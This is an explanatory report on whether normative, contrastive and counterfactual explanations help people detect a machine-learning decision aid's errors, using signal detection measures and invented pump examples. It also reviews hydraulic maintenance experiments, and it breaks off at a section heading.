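# Do contrastive and counterfactual explanations help people catch a decision aid's errors?

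## The three kinds of explanation and how catching errors is measured

A decision aid is a system that gives a person an output, such as a diagnosis, an estimate or a recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. For example, one aid uses sensor readings from a hydraulic pump to detect leaks, and another uses loan applications to predict whether applicants will default. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases, and the people who work with them usually cannot see how the inputs led to the output. Researchers in explainable AI try to address this by adding an explanation, which is some information about why the aid gave that output.

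Explanations come in three kinds, and it is an open question whether the kind affects how well people catch a decision aid's errors. The simplest kind shows what is normal for the output the aid chose. A contrastive explanation shows why the aid gave that output rather than another, and a counterfactual explanation shows what change in the input would have altered the output. The added information in these two kinds is worth showing if it helps people reject more of the aid's wrong outputs, or reject them sooner, but it may do harm if it only makes people more comfortable with whatever the aid reports.

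Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for effective human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and they argue that such oversight depends on people reliably detecting errors. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that adding a human does not by itself improve outcomes. A checker who accepts every output only adds delay, and one who rejects every output catches all the errors but makes the aid worthless. A useful checker rejects wrong outputs without rejecting many correct ones, so a test of an explanation has to count how many of each people reject.

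People who cannot reason about a tool tend to rely on it badly, which is the case for giving them explanations. The University of Toronto's *Human-AI Interaction* project makes this argument, citing predictive maintenance in nuclear power plants as work where bad reliance has serious consequences. It also acknowledges that there is no consensus on which explanations, if any, help.

In an experiment, an output is wrong if it disagrees with the correct answer as the experimenters define it. This is simple enough when they know the facts, such as whether a pump leaked. Langer and his co-authors also count unfair outputs as errors, and for those, someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can say whether a checker missed an error.

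### One pump reading, explained three ways

To see how the three kinds of explanation differ, suppose an aid reads the flow through a pump as 8.35 litres a minute and reports that the pump is leaking. A mechanic has to accept or reject that diagnosis.

A normative explanation shows what cases with the output the aid chose normally look like, so the person can compare the present case with them. "Normative" here refers to what is statistically normal, not to ethics. For the pump, the explanation would be that leaking pumps usually show a flow of 7.8 to 8.4 litres a minute. The mechanic sees that 8.35 is within this range, though near the top.

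A contrastive explanation gives the reason the aid produced this output rather than a named alternative, which philosophers call the foil. Here the foil is "normal", so the explanation adds a second range, the 8.3 to 9.0 litres a minute that normal pumps show. The mechanic can now see that the reading of 8.35 is in the middle of the overlap between the two ranges, which runs from 8.3 to 8.4, so the ranges give little reason to diagnose a leak rather than a normal pump.

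A counterfactual explanation states how the input would need to differ for the aid to give a different output. If the flow had been 8.38 litres a minute, the aid would have reported "normal". The mechanic learns that a difference of 0.03 litres a minute changes the diagnosis, and may wonder whether the flow meter is precise enough to detect it.

Let x be the reading, f the aid and y = f(x) its output. A normative explanation describes the values of x that usually go with y. A contrastive explanation keeps x fixed and compares y with a foil, y′. A counterfactual explanation moves x to a nearby x′ at which f(x′) = y′. In the pump case, a mechanic could work out the two ranges from old maintenance records without consulting the aid, because they are facts about pumps. The switch at 8.38 is a fact about the aid, so a designer can find it only by examining the aid or running it on altered readings.

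Many experiments use a fourth kind of explanation, feature importance, as the comparison. It gives the weight of each input in the output, for example that flow counted for most of the diagnosis and oil temperature for the rest. According to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…*, an experiment on loan decisions, most empirical studies of AI decision support have focused on feature importance, and the evidence on whether it improves accuracy or reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs remains inconclusive. An experiment that finds counterfactuals better than feature importance does not show whether they would also be better than a plain normal range.

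### Why the terms overlap

Authors use "contrastive" and "counterfactual" differently, though most share the core idea of a contrastive explanation. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) describes it as explaining why an event P (the fact) occurred rather than an event Q (the foil), and treats counterfactual explanations as a related type that covers what would have brought about the foil. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, presents counterfactuals as one way contrastive explanations can work. Some of the mixing of the two terms comes from the literature that introduced the contrastive idea to AI. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed social science research on explanation and wrote that people seek explanations "in response to particular counterfactual cases", by which he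 meant the foils.

Other sources distinguish between the two terms. As in the pump example, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) defines contrastive explanations as comparing outcomes and counterfactual explanations as comparing inputs. Gentile also treats counterfactual explanations as a separate kind, which a designer can add to normative and contrastive ones, in *Publications*, an annotated list that covers the experiments on a hydraulic maintenance aid.

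The overlap arises because every counterfactual explanation has a foil, even if it is unstated. If the pump aid could report "leaking", "worn valve" or "normal", then the foil in the statement about 8.38 is "normal". That statement can fairly be called contrastive in a broad sense. The narrower usage is more helpful for comparing experiments, though, because a person who sees two ranges has different information from a person who sees a tipping point.

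"Normative" also has more than one meaning. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested "normative" against "comparative" explanations, both built from drawings in a sketch-recognition program's training set rather than from numerical ranges. A study's title therefore doesn't reliably indicate what its participants saw.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

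A person can accept or reject an aid's output, and the output can be correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Their names come from signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions made on uncertain evidence. Langer and his co-authors propose the theory as a framework for human oversight of AI. The signal to detect is an error by the aid. Rejecting a wrong output is a hit, and accepting it is a miss. Rejecting a correct output is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance.

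Research on AI advice has other names for misses and false alarms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure them, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss, and underreliance as rejecting correct advice, which is a false alarm. The overreliance rate is therefore one minus the hit rate.

Hits and false alarms have to be considered together because a person can raise the number of hits just by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates this general readiness to reject from the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. It assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the distributions for wrong and correct outputs overlap. The person sets a criterion and rejects any output that arouses more suspicion than that.

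Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. An experimenter cannot observe the impressions but can recover the distance from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Someone who rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d′ of zero, however many errors happen to fall among the rejections. Response bias, the general readiness to reject or accept, has its own formula, which *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, gives alongside the one for d′:

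c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

When rejection is the response of interest, a positive c means the person is reluctant to reject, and a negative c means the person rejects readily.

In a second invented example, three mechanics, Ruth, Omar and Jan, each judge 48 diagnoses, of which 8 are wrong and 40 correct.

| | Wrong outputs rejected (of 8) | Correct outputs rejected (of 40) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Right decisions (of 48) |
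|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 8 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 1.16 | 0.26 | 37 (77%) |
| Omar | 5 | 4 | 0.625 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.48 | 41 (85%) |
| Jan | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 42 (87.5%) |

For Ruth, z(0.625) is 0.32 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so her d′ is 1.16. Omar has a much better d′ of 1.60, but he caught the same number of errors as Ruth. His d′ is higher only because he kept four correct diagnoses that she rejected. Jan has the best d′ and the best overall accuracy of the three, but he missed half of the errors.

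An explanation can therefore improve sensitivity (d′) without helping people catch more errors, and they may even catch fewer. Omar is better than Ruth at telling when the aid is wrong, and if he rejected its answers more readily, he could catch more errors than she does at the same false-alarm rate. But d′ alone doesn't show whether he did. An experiment on catching errors needs to report the hit rate alongside the false-alarm rate.

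Whether Omar or Jan did the better job depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which d′ doesn't measure. Omar caught one more error than Jan but rejected two more correct diagnoses. If a missed fault is worse than two needless inspections, Omar was the better checker. That seems likely in a nuclear plant but may not be true in a warehouse with spare pumps.

### What overall accuracy hides

Researchers often report only the share of right decisions. In the example, a fourth mechanic who accepted every diagnosis without reading it would be right 40 times out of 48, or 83% of the time. That is six percentage points higher than the share for Ruth, who caught five errors.

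The same conclusion follows less obviously from the theory. Suppose someone with Ruth's d′ of 1.16 wants only to be right as often as possible. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by five to one, this person should reject an output only when the evidence is at least five times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a correct one. On the standard model, they would make the right decision about 85% of the time, compared with Ruth's 77%, but would catch fewer than two of the eight errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of advice-taking to make the general point that when the AI is more accurate than the human, accepting more of its advice improves performance. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy by making people more willing to accept a good aid's outputs. In the loan experiment mentioned above, counterfactual explanations improved overall accuracy and increased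 reliance on the AI when it was correct, but these results don't establish whether anyone caught more of the wrong predictions.

Two people of equal ability can also get different accuracy scores. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) gives the example of a memory test in which participants see 25 faces they have studied and 25 new ones. One participant says "old" to 84% of the studied faces and 16% of the new ones. Another says "old" to 98% of the studied faces and 50% of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct overall and the second 74%, but both have a d′ of about 2.0. Their memory is equally good, and their scores differ because the second participant has a laxer criterion for saying "old".

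*A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* reports that when comparing two fingerprints, experts tend to err by answering "different" and novices by answering "same". A shift in this tendency changes the proportion of correct answers even when the ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises the same concern about decision support. When AI tools help a forensic analyst identify suspects, a low threshold for declaring a match raises the risk of false accusations, even though accuracy can remain high.

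How often the aid errs may affect a checker's criterion. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, varied how common mismatched IDs were. The frequency had no detectable effect on d′ but a clear one on the criterion, which was most lenient in the group that met few mismatches. Those people had no decision aid, so the result applies here only by analogy. It suggests that the rarer an aid's errors are, the more the checker may drift towards letting things pass. An experiment in which one output in six is wrong may therefore overstate how alert people would be in a plant where one in five hundred is.

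### Small counts and reversed labels

With only eight wrong outputs, a participant's score depends largely on a few cases. If Omar had caught six errors instead of five, his d′ would have risen by 0.36, while one fewer false alarm would have raised it by only 0.16. Averaging over participants only partly solves this problem when they all judge the same eight errors.

A mechanic who catches all eight errors has no computable d′, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual correction adds a small amount to every count. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, replaces each rate with (count + 0.5) / (trials + 1), so eight hits out of eight become 0.94 instead of 1. This correction can distort d′ when the two kinds of trial differ in number. The mechanic who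 accepts all 48 diagnoses unread has a corrected hit rate of 0.5/9 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5/41, which gives a d′ of 0.66 even though he never discriminated at all. When there are few wrong outputs and many correct ones, a modest positive d′ is therefore worth checking against the raw counts.

The labels also vary. *Beyond AI advice* counts following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Scored that way, Ruth has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.375. Changing the labels makes the two z-scores in the formula trade places and change sign, so her d′ is still 1.16 but her c goes from 0.26 to −0.26. Readers can therefore compare d′ across the two conventions, but not hit rates, because one convention's hit rate measures how often people reject errors and the other's measures how often they accept good advice.

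A more serious mismatch arises when the signal is something other than an error by the aid. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* draws on Miller to distinguish two judgements people make with a decision aid, which are whether this is a match and whether to trust the output. For the mechanic, these become whether the pump leaks and whether the aid is wrong. Someone who copies a good aid will have a high d′ on leaks, because the score reflects the aid's accuracy, but a d′ of zero on the aid's errors. Rejecting a wrong output also doesn't always lead to the right answer. A mechanic who rejects "leaking" when there are two possible diagnoses has settled on "normal", but with five, the mechanic may know that the aid is wrong and not know which diagnosis is right.

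### Speed, workload and trust

Experiments on explanations also commonly measure how long people take to decide, how much effort they say the task required, and how much they trust the aid. An explanation can improve any of these without helping anyone catch an error. Gentile separates these outcomes in summarizing the first maintenance experiment, crediting normative explanations with lower decision time and workload, and the addition of contrastive explanations with better discrimination between correct and incorrect outputs.

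A shorter decision time has at least two possible causes. The explanation may give the mechanic the relevant comparison, which saves looking up the normal range. Or it may look convincing enough that the mechanic stops checking, since accepting everything the aid says takes the least time. Speed can also affect where people set the criterion. The OECS entry lists trade-offs between speed and accuracy among the influences on it, along with instructions and incentives. A drop in decision time is encouraging when the hit rate holds steady or rises and the false-alarm rate does not grow. When the hit rate falls, the mechanic probably saved time by checking less.

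Average times are also a poor measure of how fast people catch errors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mechanic spends 20 seconds on each of 40 correct diagnoses and 30 seconds on each of 8 wrong ones, an average of about 21.7 seconds. If an explanation cuts the time for correct diagnoses to 14 seconds but doesn't change the time for wrong ones, the average drops to about 16.7 seconds even though the mechanic finds errors no faster. To show that an explanation helps people catch errors faster, experimenters would have to report the time for wrong outputs separately, preferably for just those that people rejected.

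Reported workload is ambiguous for much the same reason as time. People may report low workload because the display makes checking easy or because they have given up checking. They may report high workload because they are struggling with a cluttered screen or because they have noticed that two pieces of evidence conflict and are working out which to believe.

Trust is an even less direct measure of error detection. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people, and reliance as behaviour, which they can observe. The two can differ, since a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. Reliance is also too coarse a measure, because someone who follows a highly accurate system on every case will do well without judging any of its outputs. Raees and Papangelis want researchers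 to measure appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Their search returned 729 results, and 22 studies met their criteria, which included peer review and an objective measure of this kind. They excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answers.

In a sketch-recognition experiment by Jongejan and Holbrook, about 1,150 people drew pictures on the website QuickDraw and saw whether a program could guess what they had drawn. When the program failed, those who received normative explanations felt that they understood it better and rated its capability higher. Comparative explanations did not reliably improve people's view of the program, and the experimenters suspect this was because these explanations sometimes exposed its limits. Nobody had to detect an error, since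 participants knew what they had meant to draw. But if the experimenters are right, the explanations that best help people catch errors could score poorly on a trust questionnaire.

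## What each kind of explanation can and cannot reveal

The case for contrastive explanations comes from philosophy and psychology, and it starts from two claims that have good support. When people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than some alternative. An answer that gives only the difference between the two is short and addresses their doubt. The final step, that such an answer should help people judge whether an output is right, does not follow from these claims.

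### The argument for contrast

One event can need different explanations for different people, because the causes worth mentioning depend on the foil, the alternative with which the event is compared. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, gives the example of a famine in India. A farmer there may blame the drought, while someone at the World Health Organization may blame the government for not storing enough food. Both are causes of the famine, but the drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why it had one when other countries did not.

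*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 publications, puts first among its major findings that why-questions are contrastive, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. People often leave the alternative unstated, so an answer may not address it. In an example from *Explainable AI* (2017), someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" doesn't help if the person wanted to know why he didn't turn on the air conditioner instead, since being hot would also be a reason to turn it on.

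The second step is that a contrastive explanation can be shorter than a complete one. Miller imagines a system that identifies arthropods from five features, such as the number of legs and eyes. In his table, bees and flies differ only in the stinger and the number of wings, so the system needs to mention only those two features to explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly". Lipton's example of a car belching black smoke is closer to the mechanic's job. A complete explanation of the smoke would include many things the engine needs to run at all, and removing one of those might only stop the car. Explaining why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault.

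A contrastive explanation is shorter than a full list of causes, but the pump's is longer than a normative explanation because it adds a second range. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) also point out in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* that a contrast reduces redundancy, but people have to keep referring back to it when they evaluate the explanation.

### Why a good answer may not help a checker

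As Lipton notes, a person who asks why one thing happened rather than another presupposes that the first thing did happen. The driver in Lipton's example can presuppose this because the smoke is visible. The third step is a problem because a checker can't presuppose that the aid's diagnosis is right. The mechanic, for example, doesn't know whether the pump is leaking.

When the mechanic asks "why", the question could be about the aid's report or about the pump. "Why did the aid report a leak rather than normal?" presupposes only that the aid reported a leak, which is true even if the aid is wrong. The mechanic can get a complete and accurate answer to that question without learning anything about the pump. "Why is the pump leaking rather than normal?" presupposes that the pump is leaking, which is still in doubt.

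Lipton's *What Good Is an Explanation?* distinguishes knowing that something is so from understanding why. If an honest and expert adviser says that your hard disk is badly fragmented, you have an excellent reason to believe it but no idea why it happened. Conversely, someone checking a decision aid can understand why it gave an output without having a good reason to believe that output.

The explanations that satisfy people may also differ from those that help them check a decision aid. Miller reports that people find statistical generalisations unsatisfying as explanations unless they come with an underlying cause. The normal ranges for a pump are statistical generalisations that don't explain how a leak lowers the flow, but they still give the mechanic something to compare the reading with.

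Lipton also gives the best defence of the third step. People often decide what to believe by asking which hypothesis would best explain the evidence, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In Lipton's example, a detective concludes that Moriarty committed a crime because his guilt would explain the fingerprints and bloodstains better than anyone else's would. A mechanic can likewise ask whether a leak or a healthy pump would better explain the reading. A contrastive explanation supports this reasoning if it shows how well the foil fits the evidence. If it lists only the points in favour of the aid's diagnosis, the mechanic has nothing to weigh against that diagnosis, even though the explanation is phrased as a contrast.

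### Four ways the pump aid can be wrong

How much an explanation helps depends on why the aid went wrong. In the invented cases below, the aid reports a leak but the pump is not leaking. As before, the leak range is 7.8 to 8.4 litres a minute, the normal range is 8.3 to 9.0, and the aid switches to "normal" at 8.38.

| Cause of the error | Flow reading | In the leak range? | In the normal range? | Rise in flow needed for "normal" |
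|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untypical case: a blocked inlet, which the aid cannot report | 7.20 | No | No | 1.18 |
| Reading that fits both conditions | 8.32 | Yes | Yes | 0.06 |
| Reading next to the switching point | 8.37 | Yes | Yes | 0.01 |
| Meter that reads 0.6 too low | 8.10 | Yes | No | 0.28 |

**An untypical case.** The leak range is enough to raise suspicion about the blocked inlet, because the reading of 7.20 is well below it. The contrast and the counterfactual could hide the problem. The reading is closer to the leak range than to the normal range, so a mechanic who only compares the two will choose "leaking". The counterfactual makes the diagnosis look secure, because the flow would have to rise by 1.18 before the aid changed its output. A designer who adds either explanation therefore has reason to keep the plain range on the screen. The range will also cause some false alarms,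 because it describes what leaking pumps usually show, and a few will read lower.

When a reading fits both conditions, adding the normal range reveals the overlap, as it did for the reading of 8.35. The overlap shows that the diagnosis is doubtful, but not whether it is wrong. How often such diagnoses are wrong depends on how common leaks are, and the mechanic would see the same two ranges whether leaks were common or rare. Suppose a fifth of leaking pumps and a tenth of normal ones read between 8.30 and 8.38. If 500 pumps in 1,000 leak, the aid will report leaks in this band for 100 leaking pumps and 50 normal ones, so a third of these diagnoses will be wrong. If only 100 in 1,000 leak, the numbers are 20 and 90, and 82% will be wrong.

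The counterfactual gives a useful warning when a reading is close to the switching point, but many correct diagnoses are close to it too. Suppose the aid makes 200 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong. Forty of the 200 are close to the switching point, and 12 of those 40 are wrong. A mechanic who rejects all 40 catches 12 of the 20 errors but also rejects 28 correct diagnoses. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false-alarm rate is 0.16, which gives a d′ of about 1.27. Closeness therefore helps the mechanic tell wrong diagnoses from correct ones, even though most of the rejections are mistakes.

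When the aid uses a single reading, a contrast and a counterfactual flag much the same cases, because the switching point lies inside the overlap. With several inputs, they can flag different cases. Suppose the flow is 8.10, well below the normal range, but the counterfactual shows that the aid would have reported "normal" if the oil had been one degree warmer. A mechanic could not learn this from the flow ranges. A mechanic who knows that one degree should make no difference has found a flaw in the aid, though the pump may still be leaking.

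**A faulty sensor or bad records.** The true flow in the last row is 8.70, which is normal, but all three explanations use the meter's reading of 8.10. That reading is in the middle of the leak range, outside the normal range and fairly far from the switching point, so a mechanic who consults all three will probably be more confident in the wrong diagnosis than one who sees no explanation. Errors in the training data have a similar effect. If technicians used to record worn valves as leaks, the leak range itself is based on mislabelled pumps.

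Miller imagines a dialogue that shows the limits of such explanations. A person asks the arthropod system how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". Asked why it didn't call the animal an octopus, it replies that it is only meant to classify arthropods. Both replies are accurate, but neither would help if the labels were wrong or the animal really were an octopus. To catch such errors, the mechanic needs information from outside the aid, such as a reading from a second flow meter or a look under the pump for oil.

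### What a single contrast can hide

A contrastive explanation can expose a rival answer only if someone has chosen that rival as the foil. Lipton points out that a rise in temperature may explain why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but not why it rose rather than breaking the glass. Likewise, a flow of 8.10 separates a leaking pump from a normal one, but pumps with worn valves might show the same flow. If the foil is "normal", the mechanic sees a clear case for a leak and no sign that the valves could be worn instead. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* criticises "unilateral" explanations, which justify only the AI's recommendation, for often missing the gap in knowledge that the person wants to fill, but a contrast with the wrong foil can miss it too.

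Thinking in terms of one contrast may also narrow what people notice. Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2020), in *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, studied how 340 adults discovered patterns that held only some of the time. Some contrasts concerned who acted, and others what was acted on. For example, someone who asks why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people and ignore differences between foods. Participants had to find patterns along more than one dimension to predict outcomes as accurately as possible, but committing to one contrast made it harder to discover other patterns that also predicted the outcome.

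If a foil on a screen has the same effect, a mechanic comparing leaking with normal flow could overlook a pressure reading that points to the valve. The study is only indirect evidence for this, because its participants were looking for patterns rather than checking an aid's outputs. The published abstract also does not give the size of the effect. Still, the finding is a reason for experimenters to include errors that the displayed foil cannot reveal.

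### Facts about the aid and facts about pumps

A common objection to counterfactual explanations is that they describe the model and not the world. The aid changes its answer at a flow of 8.38, but a pump with that flow isn't necessarily healthy, and raising the flow wouldn't necessarily stop a leak.

The aid's explanation is easy to misread because it reverses the order of cause and effect in the pump. The aid diagnoses a leak because the flow reading is low, whereas in the pump a leak would cause the low reading. Lipton describes the same reversal in astronomy, where a galaxy's movement away from us explains why its light shifts towards red. The red shift is essential evidence of the movement but doesn't explain it. Likewise, "because the flow was low" explains why the aid reported a leak, but it is at most evidence that the pump is leaking. A mechanic who takes it as an explanation of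 the leak has already accepted the diagnosis.

The objection is less damaging when the person knows enough to check the aid's rule against how the world works, as with the mechanic who knows that one degree of oil temperature should not matter. Facts about the aid are then relevant, because the checker is deciding whether to trust it in this case. But finding nothing odd in one case proves little about the aid in general. *Explaining Explanations in AI* warns that an explanation of a single decision can give false assurance, because it covers only the part of the model that bears on that decision and is no evidence that the whole model is trustworthy.

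### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation helps people decide whether to follow an AI's advice only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is an aid that says whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, people must either solve the maze themselves or trust the aid. If the aid draws the path, they can quickly check whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm that the maze has a path but can't rule one out, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no other way through.

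The same type of explanation can let people verify an answer in one task but not in another. Fok and Weld compare two aids that highlight text. One gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that confirms it, so a person can verify the answer. The other classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The mistake looks reasonable because the review does contain that praise. Fok and Weld call such outputs "plausible but wrong" and think they are one reason explanations rarely reveal errors. Conversely, when an aid gives a correct answer for the wrong reason, the bad explanation can lead a person to reject the answer.

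In support, they list 29 combinations of study and task. They judge that the explanation allowed verification in five of these, and in all five the person and the AI together outperformed either alone. The pair did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so when the person saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The split is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results had been published. Outperforming both the person and the AI is also a different test from catching more errors, since an explanation could help people catch more errors and still leave the pair less accurate than a very accurate aid alone. Of the 29 entries, 18 concern feature importance, and the list describes none of them as contrastive or counterfactual.

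In the pump example, the verification argument implies that the better explanation is the one the mechanic can check more easily. The mechanic can check a range if they can take an independent measurement to compare with it. Two ranges can also show that flow alone won't settle the diagnosis, so the mechanic knows to inspect the pump. A counterfactual gives the mechanic nothing to check unless the change it names conflicts with something they already know.

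Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the aid has to say which is nearest. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to the chosen exit would help little, because people would still have to work out the paths to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to all three exits would provide a contrast by letting people compare the lengths. But people would still have to trust that each path was the shortest one to its exit, so a mistake in the path to another exit could mislead them about the aid's choice.

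## Three experiments with a hydraulic maintenance aid

A group at the University of Toronto has tested people on much the same job as the invented mechanic's in the earlier examples. In three experiments, published in 2021, 2023 and 2025, participants received a machine-learning aid's diagnosis of a hydraulic system and had to decide whether to rely on it. Each experiment had 24 participants, and the engineer Greg Jamieson co-authored all three. The 2021 experiment tested feature importance and a display of the aid's decision rules. The 2023 experiment tested normative and contrastive explanations, and the 2025 experiment added counterfactual ones, so these two come closest to comparing the kinds of explanation this report covers.

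The work began with an open-source simulation of a maintenance workplace, which Quispe, Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020) proposed in *A Machine Learning-Based Micro-World Platform for Condition-Based Maintenance* because researchers had very few platforms for testing explanations on people. In condition-based maintenance, sensor readings help staff decide whether to replace a part now, later or not at all.

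The aid's models were trained on recordings of a real hydraulic test rig. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Condition monitoring of hydraulic systems* (2018), the rig repeated the same 60-second load cycle while engineers varied the condition of its cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The pump, for example, had no, weak or severe internal leakage. The data cover 2,205 cycles and 17 sensor channels, and include the condition of these four components in each cycle.

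### The task in the 2021 experiment

In *An Empirical Study on Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi, Jamieson and Quispe (2021) recruited 24 chemical engineering students who had taken courses in process engineering and statistics. Ten had worked in process operations, for an average of 23 months. The students imagined that a company had hired them as consultants. In each trial, the aid classified the state of a valve, pump or cooler as normal, minor malfunction or failure. The student then submitted an estimate, which could differ from the aid's.

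The experimenters trained the students in the company's method so that their answers would depend less on what they already knew. The method used five designated readings for each component. A student looked up the five values on graphs, used a table to turn each value into probabilities for the three states, and averaged each state's probabilities. The state with the highest average was the right answer. This took some effort, partly because the screen could show only three graphs at a time.

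The aid also combined probabilities, but it gave the readings unequal weights. The invented example below shows how that could produce an error.

| Reading | Normal | Minor malfunction | Failure | Weight in the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flow | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Motor power | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Oil temperature | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| System efficiency | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
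| **Plain average** | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.36 | |
| **Aid's weighted average** | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.58 | |

The company's method gives "minor malfunction", but the aid reports "failure" because it gives system efficiency more weight than the other four readings combined. System efficiency is a "virtual" reading, calculated from several sensors, so it can be noisy. The company's rule was that a virtual reading within 0.5% of a threshold should get the least weight of the five, so the aid has broken the rule if the efficiency reading is that close.

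Four of the eight wrong outputs in the experiment came from incorrect weights like these, and four came from readings that the company had not designated. An output therefore counted as wrong when it departed from company practice. The rig data include the real condition of each component, but the students were not trying to discover it.

Rajabiyazdi and her co-authors also staged part of the aid's behaviour. The original model was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. It used thousands of trees and 68 features of the sensor data, too many for anyone to check by hand in a short trial. The experimenters therefore cut the features to five per component and set the weights themselves, using engineering principles. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz technique, because people behind the scenes do part of the machine's work.

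### What the displays could reveal

Each student worked with four displays, which showed no explanation, a graph of the feature weights, the aid's decision rules, or both the weights and the rules. Each student judged 12 outputs with each display, 10 correct and 2 wrong, and the experimenters balanced the order of the displays across students. In total, each student judged 40 correct outputs and 8 wrong ones, the same mix that Ruth, Omar and Jan faced in the earlier example.

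In the invented case, the graph of weights would make the error easy to see because it would show a bar of 0.6 beside system efficiency. The graph would also show any undesignated reading among the five.

The decision rules took the form "if this reading is above that threshold, then the component is failing". They revealed less because they listed only readings with a weight of at least 0.2. The smallest of five weights that add up to one can't be more than 0.2, so a virtual reading close to its threshold should not appear in a rule unless all five weights are equal. But a rule would also omit an undesignated reading with a weight of 0.15, and a student who relied on the rule would miss that reading.

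Both displays do well by Fok and Weld's standard, because students knew which readings and weights the company allowed and could check the aid's reasoning against them. Outside an experiment, people checking an aid rarely have such a clear rule. But the students could also catch every error without an explanation, by working through the company's method and comparing their result with the aid's. The explanations were therefore only a shortcut, which may have limited how much they could help.

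Even the screen without an explanation included the table of probabilities for all three states, so students could see how well each reading fitted the alternatives to the aid's answer. The experiment therefore measured what weights and rules added to that table, and did not compare a contrastive explanation with a screen that had no information about the foil.

### No detectable effect

Rajabiyazdi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the displays on any outcome. They compared each display that had an explanation with the one that had none and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so catching half of the errors gives odds of 1, and catching three quarters gives odds of 3. An odds ratio above 1 means the students did better with the explanation. The 95% intervals in this table follow from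 the estimates and standard errors in the paper.

| Explanation shown | Rejecting wrong outputs | Accepting correct outputs | Giving the right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.4) | 1.61 (0.96 to 2.7) | 1.52 (0.99 to 2.3) |
| Decision rules | 1.30 (0.55 to 3.1) | 0.88 (0.55 to 1.4) | 0.96 (0.64 to 1.5) |
| Both | 1.43 (0.60 to 3.4) | 1.19 (0.73 to 1.9) | 1.23 (0.80 to 1.9) |

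One entry, the odds ratio of 1.19 for accepting correct outputs with both explanations, corrects an apparent misprint. The paper prints this odds ratio as 0.17, which would mean a large drop in the odds of accepting correct outputs. But the paper also gives 0.17 as the logarithm of the odds ratio, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.19.

The displays also had no significant effect on response time, workload, trust or the students' confidence in their answers. The finding on confidence is less secure than the others because the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The paper reports F(3, 69) = 2.56 with p = 0.66, but that F statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

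The experimenters averaged response times over each block of 12 outputs, only two of which were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether either explanation helped people catch errors sooner.

### How little two wrong outputs can show

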